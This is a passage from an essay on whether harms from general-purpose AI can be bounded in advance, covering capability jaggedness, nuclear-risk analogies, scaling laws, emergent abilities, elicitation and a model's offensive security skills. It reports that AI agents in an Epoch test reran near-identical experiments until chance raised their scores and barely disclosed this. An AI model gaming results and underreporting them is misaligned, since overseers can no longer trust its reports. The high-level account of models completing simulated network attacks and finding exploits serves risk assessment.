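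A second worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. The improvement is still genuine. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those problems (25%) than on the ones Epoch had withheld (55%), though the difference was not statistically significant, and Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which had no such access.

Mathematicians have since moved on to harder tests. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026 and gave each model a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. That score looks low only in comparison with the 97.6%, since no human had solved any of the 68 problems.

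### Where the models still fail

Researchers use the term jaggedness for this mixture of strong performance on some hard tasks and failure on tasks that people find easy. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives an example in its 2026 edition. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. Later models tend to close particular gaps like this, so the clock result is better evidence of a pattern than of a permanent weakness.

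Learning from experience has been another weak point. Epoch AI had three models play part of a complex card game, *Earthborne Rangers*, up to 30 times. They had the rules, and the researchers encouraged them to take notes, but their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did far better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 99.9% with a special adapter but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software.

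Original research is a harder test of generality because the researcher must decide what to try and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

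The agents chose sensible directions at first, but then tested their ideas on tiny datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half the money unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics of the five-premise argument, both took part in the study. These limitations don't seem enough to explain a score of 1 out of 6.

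*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test at Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new training technique. The test compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training. It seems to have come from existing methods. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or not at all.

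The lack of an automatic check explains the failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study quite well, but it explains those in Epoch's less well, since the agents there had a score to improve and still made little progress. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still fell short of it, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea that someone has already had. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. Ordinary office work also remains difficult: Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work in November, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

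Progress could slow. A panel of experts reports every five years for AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of artificial intelligence. Its November 2026 report concludes that scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power, drove the main advances since 2021. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report as saying that new high-quality data is running short and computing costs too much. The panel expects developers to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the shift toward reasoning among the report's main findings. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is already part of that shift, and the jump on FrontierMath came after it had begun.

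### Whether premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is already true of the leading language models. They perform a very wide range of tasks, many of them well, and people regularly use them in ways their developers had not planned. A slowdown in scaling would not change this, because it would limit only later models. Michael Wooldridge, the chair of the AI100 panel, calls powerful general-purpose AI tools an everyday reality. For video models, the premise still depends partly on its words "or will become", since Veo 3 can attempt a wide range of tasks but is often unreliable.

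The more serious doubt is that some of what looks like generality may be a long list of separately trained skills, since companies now train models on huge collections of tasks. François Chollet, whose argument Krakauer recounts, holds that with enough training data a developer can make a model skilled at almost any task without the model having any general ability to reason. If all the apparent generality came from such training, premise 1 would fail in the sense the argument needs, because the developers would already have a list of the skills they had trained.

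Deliberate training does not explain everything these models can do. FLAN improved on types of task that its developers had held back from training, and Veo 3 traced edges although nobody had trained it to. But outsiders usually cannot check what a commercial model was trained on, so some of the more striking examples are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI employs roboticists, for instance, and GPT-6 Astra's skill with a robot arm may come partly from training that the company has not described.

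The failures barely weaken premise 1, which requires competence at many tasks, not all of them. A model that cannot load a washing machine can still write software. Jaggedness matters more for premise 2, because it means that testers cannot safely infer one ability from another. A model that could solve olympiad problems unexpectedly misread a clock, and a tester who saw only that failure could easily have decided that the model was harmless.

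## What it means to bound a harm in advance

A bound on a harm is a justified upper limit on its probability or size. It has to specify the harm, a period and the conditions of use. "The agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it is not a bound. A developer might instead claim that an agent has at most a 1% chance of deleting a product page during a year of updating a particular shop's catalogue. This is a bound if the developer has good reasons for the figure. Without them it is a guess, even if it turns out to be true. The limit also has to be low enough to be useful. The agent can't destroy more than everything the shop owns, but a limit that high would do little to reassure the owner.

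### Probability, size and expected harm

A limit on the size of a harm may not limit its probability, or vice versa. The shop's nightly backup, for example, limits the size of a loss but not how often the agent makes mistakes. The 1% figure limits only the probability of an accident, so an accident might still delete the whole catalogue.

Risk assessors often combine the two in a figure called expected harm, the average loss over many repetitions. They multiply the probability *p* of each possible outcome by its size *s* and add up the results:

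expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

Suppose the shop owner thinks of two accidents that could happen each time the agent runs. There is a 2% chance of an embarrassing mistranslation that costs £50, and a 0.1% chance of deleted pages that cost £2,000. The expected harm is 0.02 × £50 + 0.001 × £2,000, or £3 per run.

The owner has not considered that the agent might publish the customer database along with the French pages, which would cost £100,000. If the chance of this is one in 100,000, the total expected cost is £4, not £3. If it is one in 1,000, the total is £103. Omitting a harm always makes the sum too low, but the owner can't tell by how much without knowing the probability and size of the omitted harm.

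The owner could still set a bound with an incomplete list of accidents by adding a single entry for everything else. If no accident could cost more than £100,000, and all the unlisted accidents together had a chance of at most one in 10,000, that entry would add at most £10 to the expected cost. The argument therefore needs premise 3, about tests, and premise 5, about outside limits, as well as premise 2.

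### Four grounds for a bound

A developer could justify a bound on a harm by showing that the system cannot do the harmful thing, that it has no access to the means, that something in its surroundings would stop the harm, or that the harm has been rare over long experience.

Inability is the strongest of these grounds where it applies. The model behind This Person Does Not Exist could produce only faces, so it could never have written a computer virus. A language model can produce any text, so its developers have to test for inability by trying to make it do the harmful thing. If they fail, it may only be because they chose a bad prompt, as the results for Veo 3 showed.

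An agent with the skill to cause a harm may still lack the access it needs. One that knows how to transfer money can't empty the shop's bank account without the password. But the owner may give it the password next month, and a developer who has released a model's weights has no say in what access others give it. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, part of a US government report on open models, says that testing is useful for examining technical capabilities but can't be used to anticipate the many ways people might use a model after release.

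The surroundings include backups, locked doors and banks that block suspicious payments. How much protection they give depends partly on who controls them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), compares agents that belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents on the open internet. At each step, the organisation that deployed the agent can apply fewer of the controls itself. The shop owner can back up the shop's server, for example, but can't make a supplier's agent check an order.

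We know from long experience that kettles rarely kill people. Physicists have used the same kind of evidence to bound a much stranger danger. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people feared that it would create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years, and that the Moon and the stars were still there. From the observed rate of exploding stars, one group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million.

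Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stressed that this figure was an upper bound, not an estimate, since the evidence was consistent with no risk at all. Kent also thought the bound far too weak to reassure anyone by itself. With a world population of six billion, it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths (2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹), and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill that many people.

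A new AI model has no long record of use. It may be only a few months old, and its successor may behave differently. Even for single agents, Reid and colleagues report that researchers often disagree about how to measure how often failures occur. Tests can partly replace experience, but the number of tests limits how small a probability they can establish.

### Errors in the argument for a bound

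Any of these grounds can fail because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability we actually want is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

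Suppose a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

These inputs are invented, but serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The collider argument also had a flaw. Nobody would be around to study a destroyed planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers found and corrected this flaw.

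Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a bound with several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. On their approach, researchers can still show that a risk is small, but a very small estimate is hard to trust if it rests on a single argument.

### Two cases from nuclear physics

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe and other physicists looked into the idea and rejected it, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a fuller version of the calculation in 1946.

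The fire could spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it. Hot electrons give off radiation, and most of it escapes because air is transparent. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared the rates of gain and loss at different temperatures. Where they lacked measurements, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as a very high rate of reaction between nitrogen nuclei. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that a self-propagating reaction was unlikely at any temperature.

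The bound held because physical laws governed both rates. The physicists had to examine only one mechanism, and it failed even on pessimistic assumptions. They did not have to list everything a bomb could do, or guess who would use it and why.

Even so, Kent notes that they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. They gave no figure for the risk, but in 1959 an interviewer reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number. When asked about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and said it was far too large.

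On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

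The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. They supposedly treated the lithium-7 in the fuel, the most common form of lithium in nature, as almost inert, but it produced much of the explosion's energy. Ord and colleagues repeat this account as an example of a model that was too narrow.

Lithium-7 almost certainly does not explain why the bomb's yield was twice as large as expected. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that modern calculations at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, show only a small contribution from lithium-7. Colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got similar results with their own software. The designers knew little about lithium-7, and the estimate for one important reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954, but this does not account for the extra yield.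 Bates and Chadwick suspect other errors, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the reason may never be fully understood.

The correction makes Castle Bravo a more worrying precedent. Capable physicists were wrong by a factor of two about a device they had designed themselves, and seventy years later their successors can only guess why. If the designers had simply forgotten a reaction, a more careful list might have prevented the error.

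The predicted yield was also an estimate, not an upper bound. A bomb cannot release more energy than its materials contain, so the designers could have calculated an upper bound. It would have been at least 15 megatons and a safer basis for deciding how far away people should be.

### Which case a general-purpose model resembles

Bounding the harms of a general-purpose model is mostly like predicting the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb. The model's developers understand the training algorithm well, as the bomb's designers understood nuclear physics, but they can't calculate from it everything the trained model will do. They are worse off in one respect, because the designers at least knew that they had to predict a number of megatons. No known law limits the harms of language models in the way that radiation losses ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Some narrow questions still have firm answers.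 For example, a model on a computer with no network connection cannot send spam, whatever prompt it receives.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons may be misleading. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* concedes that, unlike the bomb, AI is software, spreads through open publication and comes from private companies. It still recommends the physicists' discipline of investigating a frightening hypothesis until the evidence is good enough to make a decision.

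A bigger difference is that a bomb test happens once and nobody can undo it. Developers can release a model to a few users, watch what happens and correct it, so they can tolerate some bad predictions. This argument is strong for harms that start small and are quickly noticed, but weak for open weights, which nobody can recall, and for harms that are already large when first noticed.

The columnist Mookie Tenembaum objects to a different part of the comparison, arguing in Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender* that Teller's fear had a mechanism physicists could calculate, while predictions of extinction by AI rely on a chain of hypotheses with no number for any step. Tenembaum expects the first serious AI disaster to resemble Castle Bravo, caused by a minor assumption that nobody thought to question.

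Tenembaum is right that a percentage without a calculation behind it is not a measurement, but optimists lack a calculation too. Bethe could dismiss the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because there was a mechanism to check. Without one, nobody can calculate a reassuring limit on harm.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases in which they can't. A champagne producer doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what proportion will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone who starts a new kind of business has no such proportion to rely on, because there are no similar cases to count.

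Some AI harms are risks in Knight's sense. A company that has used the same model to translate a million product descriptions can count the errors and expect a similar rate next month, if the work stays the same. The chance that a new model will help someone cause a disaster is much closer to Knight's uncertainty.

The boundary is not sharp, and people still have to make decisions under uncertainty. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers also lacked large statistical trials. The paper argues that experts' rough and disputed probabilities are still worth using when a choice is unavoidable, since doing nothing is also a choice. This seems right, but while such an estimate can help a developer decide whether to release a model, it does not establish a limit on what the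 model will do.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why waiting to see what harm a technology does is often a poor way to deal with uncertainty. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. People had built cities around cars by the time their other harms became clear.

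The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Collingridge was mainly concerned with how hard a technology becomes to change, and the evidence dilemma is mainly about how little governments know when they have to act. With AI, the two problems make each other worse. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and schools build services on the same few models, and a later repair to one model can disrupt every service that depends on it.

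A good bound would largely remove both problems, because a government that knew the worst a system could do would not have to wait and see. Without such a bound, a government can still favour decisions that are easy to reverse. For example, a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers.

### Products without a purpose

Ordinary safety assessment avoids much of this difficulty by starting with a product's purpose. The maker of a kettle assumes that people will boil water in it, mostly in kitchens. This assumption keeps the list of main hazards short enough to finish, even when it includes foreseeable mistakes such as switching the kettle on empty. The maker can then estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, and improve the design until the remaining risk is acceptable.

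The original proposal for the EU's AI Act started from an AI system's intended purpose. That approach suits a program such as COMPAS, which, as Boine and Rolnick describe, American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Because COMPAS had one job, critics knew what would count as an error. Its stated purpose did not prevent it from wrongly giving high scores to Black defendants more often than to white defendants, but it did make that disparity easier for critics to find.

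A language model has no single intended use from which to start a list of hazards. Its developer could declare a purpose, but a broad one such as "assisting users" is too vague to help, and a narrower one may not describe what people do with the model. Players of AI Dungeon, for instance, used it for more than fantasy stories.

Assessing each application separately may well produce a good bound on that application's harms, but it doesn't bound the harms of the model underneath. The airline in the earlier example can state what its refund chatbot is for, list what might go wrong and restrict it to prewritten replies. But Bengio and colleagues report that developers and regulators struggle to monitor everything a widely used model supports, which makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. A fault in the model can also affect many applications at once, and an assessor who examines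 only the airline's chatbot would have no reason to consider that.

### What "hard to bound" does not mean

A harm can be hard to bound and still be limited, or even small. A muddy pond is probably shallow, even if we can't see the bottom to tell how deep it is. The harm from any AI system has some limit, if only because there are a limited number of people and things to harm, but it is hard to justify a limit low enough to be useful.

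A harm that is hard to bound is not necessarily likely to be large. In September 2026 Amodei raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Homeland Security Newswire replies that we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity. Similarly, nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will lead to disaster, but Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

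Doubt about a safety argument raises a very low risk estimate, as in the example of the one-in-a-billion report, because almost any other figure would be higher. It has much less effect on an estimate that is already high. Ord and colleagues estimate that the doubt that might double a risk of 0.001% would raise a risk of 10% only to about 10.001%.

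## Can a model's abilities be predicted?

Premise 2 is that nobody can fully list, before release, what a general-purpose system can do and what people will use it for. The abilities should be easier to list than the uses, because they depend only on the model and the equipment around it, while the uses depend on millions of strangers. A developer can test a finished model for abilities, but tests reveal only those that somebody thought to look for. It would help a great deal if developers could predict a new model's abilities from smaller models they had already built.

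### Scaling laws

Developers can already predict one property of a new model very accurately. This is its loss, the average penalty for its next-token predictions. Loss falls as developers add weights and training text, and researchers call a formula that describes the fall a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

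Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers estimate the other five values by training many small models and fitting the formula to their losses. *E* is the loss that would remain however much the developer spent, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. If α is 0.3, ten times as many weights halves the second term, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and another tenfold increase halves it again. The third term doesn't change unless the developer also adds text.

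Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that the largest training runs on curves of this kind were more than ten million times the size of the smallest. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model from cheap ones before paying for it. Ganguli and colleagues thought this had done much to encourage companies to build large models.

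Customers pay for skills such as translation and programming, however, not for low loss, and Ganguli and colleagues mainly argued in 2022 that particular skills are far less predictable than loss. Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had seen only the small versions' results would have expected the larger ones to score near zero too.

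A model's loss can be predictable even when its ability to add is not, because sums are so rare in the training text that learning to add barely changes the average loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples, such as three-digit addition. Extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not have predicted these abilities.

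The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a language test called Word in Context when it had one example to follow. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the cause might be the network's design or the decision to train it on next-token prediction. Google later beat chance on the same test with PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, without making the design changes that OpenAI's researchers had proposed. The people who knew GPT-3 best seem to have misjudged what would fix a specific failure they had already observed.

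Training techniques can have thresholds too. Fine-tuning on instructions, the method behind FLAN, made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only much larger ones. A developer who tried the method on a small model might reasonably have abandoned it. But another team soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design, so the threshold was not fixed.

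Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give full marks for a perfect answer and nothing for one that is almost right. Scoring the same answers on a smoother scale can turn the sudden jump into a gradual rise.

A ten-step task shows how this happens. Suppose a model succeeds only if it gets every step right, the steps are equally hard, and success on one does not affect the others. If the chance of getting one step right is *p*, the chance of finishing the task is *p*^10. The table shows six models, each better than the last at a single step.

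| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero for three models and then rises sharply. A researcher who gave each model a hundred of these tasks would almost certainly record zero for the first model and quite possibly for the second. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues recommend better statistics as well as smoother scores. Three-digit addition is similar, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

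Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six of their emergent tasks, the models' loss was already improving while their scores were still close to chance. They objected that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get wrong. But choosing an option is also all-or-nothing, which weakens this objection. A model's probability for the right option can climb from 10% to 30% without changing which option it picks. Their stronger objection was that they could not tell from the improvement in loss how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

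Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a sudden rise in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Their argument also gives developers a good reason to measure progress on the separate steps. But all-or-nothing scores still matter, because many harms are all-or-nothing too. A burglar who gets through nine locked doors out of ten steals nothing. The second column of the table is the relevant one for such harms, and small errors in predicting the first column lead to large errors in the second. If a developer expects a new model to get 85% of steps right and it gets 95%, the chance of finishing all ten is 60%, not 20%.

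Real steps are not independent, either. An agent that notices a mistake can try again. If the model in the fourth row gets a second attempt at every step, its chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of finishing rises from 11% to 66%, without any change to its weights.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 and became the first to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The average rose moderately, by six steps, but for a network's owner the important change is that a model can now sometimes complete the whole attack.

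According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is still contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. An earlier survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports evidence that these abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

### Forecasts of test scores

If progress on the separate steps is smooth, developers ought to be able to forecast test scores from small models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, have some of the best results. They work at Apple, where they trained models with up to 17 billion weights and fitted a simple formula to their scores:

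−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

*Q* is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and *C* is the amount of computation used in training. *A* and α vary by benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller training runs and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times as large. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of two percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on a set of mathematics problems.

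An error of two points is impressive, but the method can extrapolate only from scores clearly above chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out every result less than five points above chance because such low scores were too erratic to fit. That is sensible for forecasting a familiar benchmark, but it means the formula cannot forecast an ability that has not begun to appear, such as three-digit addition in the smallest versions of GPT-3.

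Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear pattern. Some tasks followed different patterns in two sets of experiments that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

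These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues controlled how every model was trained and fitted a separate curve to each of twelve popular benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues used other people's experiments, covered more tasks, and asked whether scores had one simple relationship to loss. A developer who keeps the training method fixed can probably forecast a somewhat larger model's scores on familiar benchmarks. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) suggests that the larger model can use up to about a hundred times the computation of the small ones. On one benchmark, forecasts were useful within that limit and unreliable beyond it.

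Developers constantly change their methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this: it estimates the highest scores reached with a given amount of initial training. The researchers collected results from thousands of models that different groups had fine-tuned in different ways. For each benchmark, they drew a curve with 98% of the models below it, then checked whether it held for models released later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

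A curve like this is the closest thing in this research to a bound on ability, though it would be a fairly loose one. By design, one model in fifty is above it. Zhang and colleagues tested it only within the range of computation used for earlier models, so their results give little evidence about a model larger than any before. They warn that a new training method could raise the whole curve. This may already have happened in mathematics, one of the subjects where reinforcement learning on checkable answers has worked best.

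In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small networks to continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the text, and looked inside them for signs that this ability was about to emerge. One component of the network reliably formed before the ability did. When it appeared, Howe could forecast when the ability would arrive, about 15% of the training run in advance. The forecast window contained the true moment in all 15 of the runs kept back for checking.

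Howe then tried to make the method fail by inventing a language in which the early component was useful for a different reason. In ten runs where the ability could never develop, the component formed anyway and caused a false alarm every time. Adding a second signal fixed the problem. But the method depends on knowing which ability to expect and which component comes before it, and nobody knows this for most of what a large model can do.

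Trends across successive models have been no more dependable, and extending the older ones would have produced estimates that were too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four general measures and attributed the speedup to models trained to reason at length.

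Even a perfect forecast of a score would leave out much of what a safety assessor needs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each average 62.5% performance. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, while two others have no obvious pattern to their failures. The same forecast would be exactly right for all six, but a passenger would learn very little from it about how a particular car handles fog. Similarly, a forecast benchmark score for a language model covers only questions that someone has already written, while premise 2 is about a list of everything the model can do.

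### Abilities that grow after training

If a developer could list all of a model's abilities on the day of release, parts of the list would soon be out of date, even if nobody changed the weights. People keep getting better at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training.

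An early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Some of the prompting methods that Wei and colleagues list for it date from 2022, including having the model work through a problem in steps before answering. A list of GPT-3's abilities made in 2020 would have left out any problems it could solve only this way.

Sometimes eliciting an ability takes little more than persistence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an effort to have Mythos Preview improve on the best known attacks against weakened versions of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. The first runs ended with messages that the problem was too hard. A researcher then sent a few short messages asking for more ambitious work and left the model running for days. It produced an attack on one weakened version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The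 attack is still hopelessly impractical and does not threaten the full cipher, but a tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model couldn't improve on the known attacks.

Longer computation has a larger and more regular effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests that gave agents different token limits on the same tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could complete security tasks that take a person about two hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, this rose to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a low limit underestimates the newest models most.

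More computation doesn't improve performance on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails. Hacking is one such task, because an agent can easily check whether it has broken into a computer.

A developer could keep the list accurate for longer by stating a budget, such as "with no more than 2.5 million tokens". If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can enforce that limit. If the weights are open, users can run the model for as many tokens as they can afford, and AISI expects large budgets to become easier to afford as the cost of each token falls. Computation used after training also creates a problem for laws triggered by training computation, because it doesn't count towards the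 trigger.

Developers also update models between releases. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview soon after its first tests. The newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three with the earlier version. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before.

### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company's researchers had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They describe the skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy,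 which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

The change from the previous model was abrupt. In March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times.

A working attack is an all-or-nothing result, so the reply from Schaeffer and colleagues applies here. Anthropic also ran a test that graded the crashes a model could cause on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest levels about 250 to 275 times, and Mythos Preview reached them 595 times. At the highest level, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten. Results at the two lowest levels roughly doubled, which is much less startling than the Firefox result. Someone who watched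 only those levels would have seen steady progress but had no obvious way to tell when the severe crashes would begin.

A developer that "did not explicitly train" a model for a skill may still have expected the skill to appear. Security work is close to programming, and AISI had recorded rising security skills for years, so it should not have been surprising that a model better at programming was also better at breaking into computer systems. Outsiders also can't check what was in the training data. But nobody seems to have publicly forecast how large the jump would be.

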